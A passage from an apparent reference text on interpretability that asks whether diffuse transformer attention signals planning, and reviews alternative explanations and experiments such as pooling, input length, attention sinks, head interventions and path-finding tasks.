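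Entropy did not measure how far back attention reached in these texts. With normalised entropy, anchors attended slightly further back than explorers. With raw entropy the order reversed, partly because tokens late in a response have more positions to attend to. The study's main evidence comes from training. It includes the attention maps of one anchor and one explorer as illustrations, which are "not intended as standalone causal evidence".

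### Training on the marked tokens

Li and colleagues used their measures in reinforcement learning, as did *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*. In their version, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens of correct solutions more likely and those of incorrect solutions less likely. GRPO, a standard method, gives every token in a solution the same credit, regardless of how much it contributed.

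Li and colleagues multiplied the credit of selected tokens by 1.5. In two versions, they selected preplan tokens or the 40% of tokens with the highest FAI. A third, coupled version moved part of an anchor's bonus to the preplan token before it if the anchor depended mostly on its neighbours. For comparison, they also gave the bonus to random tokens and to tokens where the model was uncertain what to write next. The table shows per cent accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target, and average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems.

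| Tokens with extra credit | Countdown (4B model) | Mathematics (8B model) |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 52.6 | 39.4 |
| Random | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| High uncertainty about the next token | 57.7 | 40.1 |
| Preplan tokens | 59.9 | 41.3 |
| Anchors | 60.4 | 42.1 |
| Coupled | 63.1 | 43.2 |

Rewarding the tokens that scored lowest on the coupled measure reduced the mathematics average to 32.5%, which suggests that the measures identify tokens that are useful to train on.

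That does not make them measures of planning, and one of Li and colleagues' comparisons is evidence against it. For the 4B model, the coupled version raised the mathematics average from 37.1% to 39.2% when it used attention from the middle third of the layers. With attention from the bottom or top third, the average was below that of plain GRPO. Yet the link between preplan tokens and anchors was weakest in the middle layers, at 51.7% against 41.1% by chance, compared with 56.9% against 35.6% in the top third. If the gains came from rewarding a planning rhythm, one would expect them to be largest where that rhythm is clearest. Li and colleagues instead suggest that the middle layers do better because the abstract structure of a problem emerges there.

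*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* restricted training to one group of tokens at a time, using a method related to GRPO. Training on all tokens gave an average of 34.4% on four mathematics benchmarks, and training on a random 20% gave 33.7%. Training on anchors alone was stable but reached only 31.7%. Training on explorers alone averaged 22.1%, because five of eight runs collapsed, for instance into very short responses. The other three runs averaged 35.8%, and on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, they scored 12.3%, compared with 5.8% for training on all tokens.

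The study selected those three runs because they had succeeded, so it treats them only as a hint that explorers carry a useful signal. Someone who links diffuse attention to planning could read more into them. The study's own method kept all tokens and shifted the emphasis during training from low to high entropy. This raised the average to between 37.2% and 37.4%, with little difference between entropy taken from an early, a middle or a late layer. The reverse order gave 36.9%. Several quite different ways of weighting tokens by attention can therefore improve training, and none of the gains depends on the weights showing where the model plans.

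When discussing the scope of their method, Li and colleagues say they do not treat attention maps as complete causal accounts of reasoning. They describe the preplan-and-anchor pattern as a useful way to assign credit "rather than a complete theory of LLM reasoning". The training results support this more modest claim well.

### A written plan and internal lookahead

Bogdan and colleagues give an example of a sentence that might be called a plan. Their model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four and got 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. It then expressed doubt and wrote that it could instead convert the number to decimal and find how many binary digits that value needs. From this sentence on, continuations reached the correct answer, 19, much more often.

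The sentence describes steps the model has not yet taken, and it guides the model's later steps. This is a form of planning, but the plan is stored in the text, where later positions can retrieve it through attention like any other sentence.

For internal lookahead, the model would have to represent the decimal calculation or its result internally before writing the first word of the plan, and that representation would have to influence the words it chose. A heuristic could produce the same sentence, since writers who doubt one method often try another, and the model has seen many worked solutions. Attention from later sentences cannot distinguish these explanations, because those sentences can attend to the written plan equally well in both cases.

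When resampled from the same point, the model sometimes used the decimal conversion and sometimes began by writing the first digit in binary, which led to a wrong answer. So the choice of method was still open just before the plan appeared. The plan may have formed only as the model wrote it, or the model could have represented several methods internally and picked one at random.

Defenders of these studies might reply that written plans are what matters because they steer the model to its answer, and there is fairly strong evidence that they do. In a problem about page numbers, a sentence stating a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a later sentence that began on the 4s by 39 percentage points. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions changed in later sentences. In the binary example,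 blocking the sentence that expressed doubt markedly changed the predictions in the sentence where the model noted that it now had 19 digits instead of 20. The researchers caution that blocking attention puts the model in a situation it did not encounter in training, but the results had a positive rank correlation with those from resampling, at 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart.

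These experiments show that models use what they have written, including their plans. To test for internal lookahead, a researcher would have to change the model's internal values before it writes a plan and see whether the plan changes. Researchers have run such experiments on rhyming verse, where it is easier to predict which word the model might be planning.

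## How attention becomes diffuse without planning

A head can spread its attention over many positions without representing any future step. It may be averaging information about the present, attending to so many positions that none receives a large share, or contributing nothing for the current input. The model may also have failed to find what the task requires. Altering the head should produce different results depending on the cause, so experiments can distinguish these cases from an evaluation of possible futures.

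### Averaging over the present

A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors. Suppose a head in a chess network gives each of the 64 squares the same weight, and one component of the value vector is 1 on squares with a white pawn and 0 elsewhere. That component of the output is then the number of white pawns divided by 64, so later layers can compute the count from it. This averaging is called pooling. A head that put 0.97 of its weight on one square could not count pawns, because its output would hardly depend on the other 63 squares. The pooling head has the highest possible entropy for 64 squares, 4.16 nats, even though it uses only information about the current board.

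The same attention weights produce a different summary when the values change. For example, if White's pieces have positive values according to their strength and Black's have negative ones, the output is the material difference divided by 64.

The strong chess network described earlier has a last-layer head, L15H14, that weights all opposing pieces about equally. If such a head gave no weight to other squares, it could not count those pieces, because its weights sum to 1 whether there are 16 of them or four. With a value of 1 for each pawn and 0 for every other piece, it would return 0.5 for eight pawns among 16 pieces and also for two pawns among four. It would measure the proportion of pawns but not the number of pieces. To recover that number, it would have to give some weight to another square. If one extra square gets the same weight as each of k pieces, its share is 1/(k + 1), from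 which k can be calculated.

Attention also flattens when the items are similar. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) examines this in attention-based regressors, which predict a number from a set of items. In these models, each of n similar items gets a weight of about 1/n, and the output moves towards the average of the set. The proposed remedy is to divide the scores by a temperature that falls as the items become more alike. For example, scores of 0.1 and 0 give weights of 0.52 and 0.48. Dividing the scores by 0.02 makes them 5 and 0, and the weights become 0.993 and 0.007. The same item gets the larger weight in both cases, so high entropy may reflect only the small scale of the head's scores.

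A model can also draw evenly on many items without diffuse attention when it answers. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven language models a sequence of letters, one per conversation turn, and asked which of two target letters had occurred more often. The correct method gives every letter equal influence. The researchers used regression to measure how much the letter at each position actually influenced the model's final preference.

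When the models answered directly, the last letters had far more influence than the rest, and the models did little better than guessing or worse. When they reasoned in writing first, the letters had nearly equal influence. In both cases, attention from the position that produced the answer stayed concentrated on the first and last letters. The researchers measured this in four of the models, using heads that responded to the letters. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models went through the letters in order and wrote down intermediate counts, and part of the attention from the answer position then went to those counts. Because the models had pooled the evidence over many steps, the final attention map did not show how much of the sequence the answer depended on.

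### Long inputs

Suppose a head scores one position Δ higher than the other n − 1 positions, which all have the same score. The weight of the preferred position is

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

| Positions (n) | Weight if Δ = 5 | Normalised entropy if Δ = 5 | Weight if Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.997 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

With Δ = 5, the preferred position always gets about 148 times as much weight as any other. That is 70% of the attention among 64 positions but only 1.5% among 10,000, because so many other positions share the total. The head follows the same rule with the same strength on both inputs, but its attention map looks fairly sharp on the short one and almost uniform on the long one.

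Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this eventually happens to every head of a standard transformer that attends to its whole input. If δ is the difference between the highest and the lowest score, every weight a satisfies

e^(−δ) / n ≤ a ≤ e^δ / n

If δ cannot exceed some fixed limit, all weights must shrink towards 0 as n grows. The rest of the proof shows that δ has such a limit. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors lie in a bounded region. Each layer either applies a continuous function to the vectors or averages them, and both keep the results within a bounded region, however long the input is. The queries and keys are therefore bounded, and so are the scores.

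The limit could still be too high to matter in practice, so the researchers measured δ in two small open models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. A head with δ = 5.8 can give no token more than about 8% of its attention on an input of that length. But some heads had much larger values, up to 32.7 in Gemma 7B, and a head like that could keep its attention sharp on any realistic input.

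Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, but only 53.8% of the time with 1,024 items and 12.4% with 16,384, as its attention spread more evenly across the items. The task involves no future steps, so this spread cannot reflect an evaluation of consequences. Lowering the softmax temperature when entropy was high raised accuracy with 1,024 items only slightly, to 57.7%. *SEMA* (2025) extends the theory to other forms of attention that normalise their scores, and cites evidence that linear attention, which needs less compute, disperses much faster than softmax attention.

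In written reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens, length could explain diffuse attention, because each new token has more predecessors to attend to. This is a serious alternative to any explanation based on deliberation. Length explains much less in Davis and Sukthankar's chess model, where a head with Δ = 5 would still give its preferred token a weight of 0.89 among 20 positions. Leela's network always has the same number of squares, so any difference in entropy between heads or boards must come from the attention scores.

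### Idle heads and attention sinks

A position's attention weights always sum to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to add. Many heads in language models then put most of their weight on the first token, whose value vector is very short, so they add almost nothing to the residual stream. Such a token is called an attention sink, a term from a 2023 paper by Xiao and colleagues, who found that models need to keep these tokens when they otherwise attend only to a sliding window of recent text. Other researchers had described the phenomenon in 2019 as "null attention" or a "no-op", an operation that changes nothing.

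Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker that opens the text. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the opening marker the shortest, so the head's output is large after an apostrophe and close to zero otherwise. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) likewise reports that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. The token still attracts attention because its key points in a similar direction to the queries.

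Attention sinks are common in large models. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B give the first token an average weight above 0.8, rising to 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version. In small models they trained, sinks were almost absent after training on texts of 128 tokens and became more common with longer texts. They argue that sinks limit how much information the tokens exchange, since too much mixing would make their vectors too similar.

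An idle head with a sink has concentrated attention, but it can look diffuse if a researcher leaves out the first token. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.001 to each of 100 others. Its normalised entropy is 0.17. If the researcher drops the first token and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, they become uniform and the normalised entropy rises to 1.

Removing the sink from the model's input also spreads attention. When Barbero and colleagues removed the opening marker from the input of Gemma 7B, attention became much smoother in the heads they display. Replacing a single word, such as "greatest" with "best", then had a larger effect on the vectors of other tokens. In small models always trained with the marker at the start of the text, removing it cut the share of sink heads from 91% to almost zero and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.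 The spread of attention here accompanied a breakdown of the model. A chess network with one position per square has no opening marker, so an idle head might spread its weight over squares whose value vectors are short or cancel one another out.

Attention weights are misleading unless we also look at the value vectors. For example, a head might give a weight of 0.9 to the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.01 to each of ten other tokens, whose value vectors have length 5. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09. The others contribute 0.05 each, or up to 0.5 together if their vectors point the same way, so the small weights spread across many tokens can account for most of the output. In another head, the same small weights might fall on short vectors and contribute almost nothing.

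### Uncertainty and failure

Diffuse attention often accompanies wrong answers. In *Focusing by Contrastive Attention*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about images. They measured the entropy of attention over the image as the model produced its last token. Accuracy fell from about 76% to 65% as entropy rose from 5.1 to 6.8 nats. Entropy was also higher for images with more edges and more varied colours. They conclude that visual clutter impairs reasoning by dispersing attention, although cluttered images may also be harder for other reasons.

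To reduce clutter, they compared the model's attention while answering the question with its attention while writing a general description of the image. They then masked everything except the regions that stood out in the comparison, and enlarged those regions. On V*, a benchmark that requires close visual inspection, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 50.3% to 57.1%, and that of the older LLaVA-1.5-7B from 38.7% to 66.5%. Because the method changes the image itself, the improvement can't be attributed to attention alone. Diffuse attention was not a failure when the model was asked to describe the whole image. Its attention was then close to uniform, presumably because no region was more relevant than the others.

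*Knowing When to Stop* (Xu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on planning because it analyzes a robot-control model in which some positions represent future actions. The model, π0.5, receives camera images and an instruction and generates 50 successive actions at once. Each action attends to 968 visual and language tokens. Attention from the first actions was concentrated, mostly on the instruction. Attention from later actions was more diffuse, and its entropy levelled off close to the maximum of 6.88 nats.

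The most distant actions have the most diffuse attention, which doesn't seem to be a sign of careful planning. Xu and colleagues compared the actions with those in recorded demonstrations and found that the quarter with the highest attention entropy had 10.4 times the average squared error of the rest. Distant actions are harder to predict anyway, but entropy and error still had a partial correlation of 0.214 after controlling for each action's place in the sequence. Xu and colleagues interpret the plateau as a sign that the current camera image offers little guidance for the later actions. Their method has the robot stop there and generate new actions from a fresh image, which improved average success over executing a fixed number of actions.

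The correlation is weak, and the researchers combined the weights from all heads and layers before computing entropy, which can make focused heads look diffuse. A supporter of the planning interpretation could also argue that hard problems require more deliberation and cause more errors, so diffuse attention would correlate with errors even if it helped. Neither study rules this out. Doing so would require changing the attention while keeping the problem the same.

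### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as text classification and question answering. The weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, including how much the output changed when they removed the word. For many inputs, they also found very different weights that produced almost the same prediction. They therefore argued against treating the original weights as the reason for the prediction.

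In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative attention weights separately for each input while keeping the rest of the network fixed, so the weights did not belong to any trained model. When they trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights, those weights guided a simpler classifier less well than the originals did. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding another set of weights does not disprove the first.

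Their reply included a simple check that is also useful for studying planning. They trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform. On some datasets, these did about as well as networks that had learned their attention weights, so the learned weights explain little there.

The two papers disagreed partly about what counts as an explanation, and later work has not settled on a single definition. There is more agreement on what an attention map can establish. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026), a survey of attention methods, notes that mechanistic studies have repeatedly found that attention patterns alone do not reliably identify the algorithm a model uses. Singh therefore treats visible weights as one aid to interpretation among several, and distinguishes seeing them from causal understanding. Transformers also have many layers of attention, so a late head attends to vectors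 that earlier heads have already changed, a difficulty that barely arose in 2019.

### Heads with several functions and hidden rules

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of this difficulty from Claude Haiku 3.5, a production language model from Anthropic. The HeadVis tool shows what a head attends to across a broad range of texts and breaks attention scores down into features, which are recognizable pieces of information in the model's vectors, such as "this token relates to Zambia".

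One early head turned out to have three unrelated functions:

- In years from 1000 to 1999, which the model splits into two tokens, it attends from the second part to the first, for instance from "776" to "1". It does this strongly only up to 1986.
- In long words that span several tokens, it attends from one part to an earlier part, as from "ability" to "interpret".
- From a line break, it attends to the previous line break, which helps the model keep track of the width of a line.

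The researchers previously knew about only the last of this head's three functions. Each function is simple, but an attention map averaged over many texts would mix all three and look much less orderly than a map of any one of them.

A head in the middle layers was harder to understand. Luger and colleagues had studied it in multiple-choice questions, where it finds the correct answer. On ordinary text, its attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what it was doing, which they found typical of middle layers. The features suggested that, in general, the head attends from positions where the model is about to mention something to content that the model has marked as relevant, and copies that content. They checked only a handful of examples and are not sure that this is the head's only function.

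This head involves information about what the model is about to write, but the features concern the output that the head is helping to produce at that moment, such as an answer to a multiple-choice question. Lookahead would require a later step to influence the present one. The attention map did not show the features or their role.

The clearest example of a hidden rule comes from another middle-layer head. In a text about a trip to Zambia, this head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. This looks arbitrary on the attention map because the map doesn't show that an earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". The later head tends to attend between places that do not belong together, so it responded to the mismatch between Ivory Coast and Zambia.

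Luger and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the text. The weight fell to 0.08 when they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and to 0.10 with Lusaka, the Zambian capital. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. They also wrote 185 sentences stating that five cities were all in the same country, although one was not. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The rule does not account for everything the head does, but it explains an attention weight that no one could have explained from the words alone and that it would have been wrong to attribute to long-term reasoning.

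Even when we can describe what a head attends to, we may not know how much it matters. When Gupta and colleagues ablated heads in TabPFN, they found two equally selective first-layer heads with very different effects. In a second task, the network had to predict the square of the sum of 50 numbers. One head's normalised entropy was at least 0.63 at every layer measured, while another's fell as low as 0.22. Ablating the more diffuse head changed the predictions more, by up to 0.035 standard deviations, compared with 0.023 for the more selective one.

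Concentration did matter somewhat in that network. On the simpler task, patching the most influential head's activations had the largest effect in layer 6, where the head's attention was most concentrated, but ablating it had the largest effect in layer 0. The figures show that a diffuse head can matter more than a selective one, though they may not generalize because Gupta and colleagues used only two artificial tasks.

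### Changing only the distribution of attention

The most direct way to test whether an attention pattern matters is to replace it with an equally diffuse one. The researcher keeps the total attention to a group of positions fixed and changes only how the head divides it among them. *Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs this test on models that answer questions about images. Before answering, these models generate latent tokens, which are internal vectors that do not correspond to words. Many researchers had assumed that these vectors store visual evidence.

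Guo and colleagues found little support for that assumption, but in several models, attention to the image was more concentrated during the latent tokens than during the answer. The difference in entropy reached between 1.90 and 2.43 nats, in layers 25 to 27. They therefore asked whether this focused attention could help by itself, and took the V* questions that each model answered correctly with latent tokens but incorrectly without them. They removed the latent tokens and changed the image attention during the answer in one of three ways:

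- Transplant: they used the distribution that the model had produced during its latent tokens.
- Random: they used a distribution with the same entropy but centred on random parts of the image.
- Target: they directed the attention to the part of the image that contained the answer.

The table shows the percentage of questions that each change recovered.

| Model | Questions | Transplant | Random | Target | Transplant minus random (95% interval) |
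|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH-SFT | 45 | 47 | 42 | 60 | +5 (−6 to +16) |
| MVH-RL | 18 | 39 | 33 | 56 | +6 (−11 to +23) |
| ILVR-Stage1 | 78 | 36 | 33 | 49 | +3 (−5 to +11) |

The model's own pattern did slightly better than the random one in all three models, but every interval for the difference includes zero. Without the random control, the transplant would have looked like strong evidence that the model's attention was directed at the right positions. Guo and colleagues point out that the samples are too small to establish that the two patterns are equivalent.

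The recovery rates need some caution because the model had answered all of these questions incorrectly without latent tokens, so changing its answers could not lower its score. If a question has four options, switching at random to one of the other three would recover a third of such questions on average. The random pattern recovered 33% to 42%, so its effect may have come partly or entirely from such switching. The higher rates for the target pattern suggest that directing attention to the right place does help. It would also help to apply the same changes to questions that the model had answered correctly and count how many it then got wrong.

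The same method could test a diffuse late head in a chess network. A researcher would shuffle the head's attention weights among the squares, which leaves their entropy unchanged, and check whether the network still finds moves that depend on a later move. If performance didn't change, the head's choice of squares would not matter for those moves. The test works best for heads with moderately diffuse attention. If the weights are perfectly uniform, shuffling changes nothing, so the test can't distinguish a head that pools information from one that compares possible futures.

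### What each explanation predicts

Four tests together can separate the explanations better than any one alone. The first replaces the head's weights with uniform ones, as in Wiegreffe and Pinter's check, but in a network that has already been trained. The second ablates the head. The third uses two inputs that differ in a later step, such as a rook move to h4 that is possible on only one of the two boards. The researcher patches the vector at the position that should represent this step, but only where the head reads it. The fourth trains a probe to identify future steps from the head's output and compares it with a probe given only simple features of the present input.

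Ablation can distinguish a head that pools information from one that evaluates possible futures only if the inputs where a later step matters are about as difficult as those where it doesn't. Patching results are harder to interpret because changing the later step usually requires changing the present board, and a pooling head may respond to that change. Diffuse attention can also have several causes in the same head. For example, a head that looks ahead will still become more diffuse on a long input.

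The following predictions are this reference's deductions from the mechanisms, not published findings. They assume that no other head compensates when a researcher changes one.

| Explanation | Replace weights with uniform ones | Ablate the head | Patch a future-relevant position | Probe for future steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel evaluation of futures | Performance falls where a later step matters, unless the weights were already uniform | Performance falls mainly where a later step matters | The choice shifts to suit the patched future | The probe finds several alternative futures and beats the comparison probe |
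| Pooling | Little change if the head pools over all positions; a larger change if it pools over a subset | Performance falls wherever the summary matters, whether or not a later step does | The output changes only as far as the patch alters the summary | The probe does no better than the comparison probe |
| Idle head | Little change if the value vectors are short or cancel out; possible harm if the head relied on a sink | Little or no change | Little or no change | The probe does no better than the comparison probe |
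| Length | More change on short inputs than on long ones | The effect of the preferred position shrinks as the input grows | Any effect grows when the researcher removes irrelevant positions | No specific prediction, because length does not determine what the head computes |

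## Small tasks where the right plan is known

In a path-finding task, a model must get from one node to another in a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Researchers know which edges lie on the right path, so they can measure how much attention the model gives them. In chess or written reasoning, there is little to check an attention map against, because nobody can say in advance which positions a planning model should attend to. Researchers can also train a small network on path-finding alone, which makes it much easier to work out what each part does.

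### A graph traced by hand

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used star graphs, in which k branches of equal length leave a central node, the source. Each branch has m further nodes, and the last node of one branch is the target. The model has to name the first node on the branch that leads to the target. The following edge list describes a graph with three branches of depth 3:

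3–9, 5–4, 8–1, 7–3, 6–0, 5–2, 4–6, 2–8, 5–7

The source is 5 and the target is 9. Node 9 appears in only one edge, 3–9, so the path must pass through 3. The other edge containing 3 is 7–3, and the other edge containing 7 is 5–7, which reaches the source, so the answer is 7.

Searching forward from the source takes more work than tracing backward from node 9. Nodes 4, 2 and 7 are all neighbours of the source, and nothing near the source shows which one leads to 9. A forward search has to follow the three branches, either all at once or one after another, until it reaches 9. Tracing backward takes m steps and follows only one branch.

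The branches have equal lengths, and the node numbers and edge order are random, so there is no obvious shortcut. A model that guesses among the source's k neighbours is right with probability 1/k. To do better, it has to combine information from edges along the whole branch. Xu and colleagues left out graphs of depth 2, where a model could name the target's only neighbour. They also required the answer with no written steps, so the model had to do all the work internally.

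### The backtracking ratio

Xu and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on these graphs, using a separate network for each combination of k and m. They then examined the attention of the last input token, from which the network produces its answer. Their backtracking ratio (BR) is the share of this token's attention to edges that goes to the edges on the correct path:

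BR = attention to on-path edge tokens / attention to all edge tokens

Both quantities are sums over all layers. Neither includes attention to the separators between edges or to the tokens that state the source and target. Suppose one layer gives 0.8 to on-path edges and 0.1 to the others, while a second gives 0.1 and 0.2. The ratio is then 0.9/1.2, or 0.75.

In the example above, three of the nine edges lie on the path, so uniform attention gives a ratio of 1/3. In general, m of the km edges lie on the path, so uniform attention gives 1/k. A network that traces the path backward should have a higher ratio.

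The ratio does not depend on the order in which the layers attend to the edges. A network whose last token attended only to the edge 3–9 in every layer would have a ratio of 1 without tracing anything. Xu and colleagues therefore examined the maps layer by layer. In the networks that solved graphs with four or five branches of depth 3, the last token attended to the target in the shallow layers and to edges progressively closer to the source in the deeper layers, the same order in which we traced the example by hand.

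### Uniform attention with and without a strategy

The networks solved graphs of depth 3 with two to five branches, but failed with ten. At depth 4 they failed for every number of branches, and adding layers or heads or using longer vectors did not help. In all the depth-4 networks, the backtracking ratio was within about 0.01 of 1/k, and the maps showed no clear pattern.

One successful network looked the same:

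| Branches and depth | Result | Backtracking ratio | Attention maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2, m = 3 | Solved | 0.50 | No discernible pattern |
| k = 2, m = 4 | Chance level | 0.49 | No discernible pattern |
| k = 4 or 5, m = 3 | Solved | Well above 1/k | Trace from target to source |

Xu and colleagues suggest that with two branches, the network can follow one at random and choose the other if the first does not reach the target. They did not test this explanation by intervening on the network.

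They expect a near-uniform ratio from a network that searches all branches in parallel or searches blindly, and they say the failed networks' ratios are consistent with this. But they also interpret the lack of structure in those networks' maps as a sign that the networks had not found a coherent strategy. The training records favour the second interpretation. At depth 4, the networks for two to five branches first learned to name any neighbour of the source and then memorized the training graphs, while their accuracy on new graphs stayed at chance. The network for ten branches did not learn to name a neighbour reliably.

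A near-uniform attention map could therefore reflect a working parallel search, no strategy at all, or the effects of pooling and input length described earlier. Here we can use accuracy to tell whether the model is searching, because only a multi-step calculation can beat chance. In chess or ordinary text, a model can do well using heuristics, so high accuracy does not show that it is searching.

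A concentrated map also does not establish that the network searched backward. The network could follow all three branches in parallel at the positions of the edge tokens, with its last token only reading the result from the edge 5–7. The backtracking ratio would then be 1 even though the network had searched forward, because the ratio describes only one position and a transformer can do much of its computation at others.

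An intervention can provide better evidence. Changing the edges 3–9 and 6–0 to 3–0 and 6–9 moves the target to another branch, so the correct answer changes from 7 to 4. A researcher could run the network on the original graph but replace its internal values at those two edges with the values from the changed graph. If the network uses the far end of the branches to choose its answer, the answer should shift towards 4, even if the attention looks diffuse.

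### How deep language models can plan without writing steps

Xu and colleagues gave the same task to large language models, again without written reasoning. They fine-tuned most of the models on graphs of a single depth and counted a depth as solved if a model beat chance for at least one number of branches (p < 0.00001). OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so it received three solved examples in its prompt instead.

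| Model | Greatest depth solved |
|---|---|
| Small transformer | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 |

Larger models handled many branches much better than smaller models did, but greater depth only slightly better. Graph size does not explain the depth limit, since GPT-4o failed on 13-node graphs with two branches of depth 6 but solved 31-node graphs with ten branches of depth 3.

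The fine-tuned models stayed at chance when trained on problems of six, seven or eight steps, but some models trained on five-step problems could partly solve these longer ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is discovering the strategy when training rewards only the final answer. When they trained the language models to write out the path backward, the models solved graphs of depth 20 after about 20 training updates. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) supports this theoretically. It proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees, and apply the method to unseen trees, if it writes out the steps.

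When the fine-tuned models failed on graphs deeper than those they had trained on, they often named a node on the correct branch but too far from the source. This accounted for 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. In the example, a model that traced backward from 9 and stopped one step early would answer 3, whereas a forward search that stopped early would not yet have identified the correct branch. The errors therefore provide evidence for backward tracing without relying on attention, which Xu and colleagues analyzed only in the small transformers.

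If this limit applied generally, diffuse attention would be unlikely to reflect a long chain of internal steps. However, Xu and colleagues mention earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mix of shallow and deep problems learned to look at least 15 steps ahead. Chess games contain a similar mix, since a network can learn from checkmates in one move before it learns from checkmates in three, so the limit may not apply to networks trained on chess.

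### A circuit that traces a tree backward

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, worked out in detail how one network finds a path through a tree. Each tree had 16 nodes, with at most two children per node. The network had six layers with one attention head each. It received the list of edges, the goal and the root, and wrote the path from root to goal one node at a time. It found the complete path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

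Edges in these trees have a direction, from parent to child. If the branch from the earlier example were part of such a tree, its edges would be 5→7, 7→3 and 3→9. To choose the first step from root 5 towards goal 9, the network would proceed as follows:

| Layer | What the last position attends to | What it copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal | 9 |
| 2 | The edge 3→9 | 3 |
| 3 | The edge 7→3 | 7 |
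| 4 | The edge 5→7 | 5, the root |

For each edge, the first layer also copies the parent to the child's position. A later head that attends to the position of 9 can then read its parent, 3, from the same place. Brinkmann and colleagues call these later heads "deduction heads" and the whole procedure "backward chaining". Each layer after the first can climb one level, so the last position can cover up to five edges.

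They tested this account with causal scrubbing, a form of activation patching that replaces a component's output with one that should mean the same thing if the hypothesis is right. For instance, if the head in layer 3 only reports which node is two edges above the goal, then its output from any other tree with the same node at that place should serve equally well. They measured the share of performance that remained after such a replacement:

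(loss after replacement − loss of uniform guessing) / (loss of the intact network − loss of uniform guessing)

If the three losses were 0.4, 2.8 and 0.1, for example, the share would be 2.4/2.7, or 89%. In the experiment, the share was close to 100% for paths of up to five edges. This result is strong evidence for the hypothesis because the experiment tests what the heads' outputs represent as well as whether they matter.

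On longer paths, the network also traces backward from other nodes. It does this at what Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, which are positions whose own content it no longer needs, such as commas. The last position then joins these partial paths to its own. Replacing the values at the register tokens had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but a significant effect on longer ones. The backtracking ratio would miss the tracing at register tokens because it measures only the last position's attention to edges on the correct path.

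The network meets this reference's definition of lookahead, because it represents later nodes on the path and uses them to choose the next one. It is less clear whether the network searches, because each node in a tree has only one parent, so tracing backward from the goal involves no choice between alternatives. Researchers who study planning in a puzzle game, discussed below, regard the task as much simpler than planning.

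### Diffuse attention in the last two layers

In an earlier report on the same kind of network, *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023) described most of the backward tracing. They showed on one tree how successive heads moved from the goal, 4, to the edge 0→4 and then to 3→0. They also changed a single edge and found that patching the values at its position had a large effect on the answer. But in the second-to-last layer, attention went to nearly every edge, and they wrote that they were "still pretty confused" about the last two layers.

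Brinkmann and colleagues later found that these diffuse heads support a simpler rule for cases in which backward chaining cannot reach far enough. When the path is long, the heads attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of its child and raises the score of its parent. Suppose each change is one point and consider four kinds of node:

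| Node | As a child | As a parent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of the current node, with one child of its own | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Child of the current node, with no children | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Node elsewhere in the tree, with one child | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Node elsewhere in the tree, with no children | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The rule favours children of the current node that have children of their own. This often helps when the goal is far away, because a node with no children cannot lead to it. Brinkmann and colleagues call the rule a one-step lookahead but also describe it as a heuristic. It is a heuristic in the sense used here because it checks whether a node is a dead end without checking whether the node leads to the goal.

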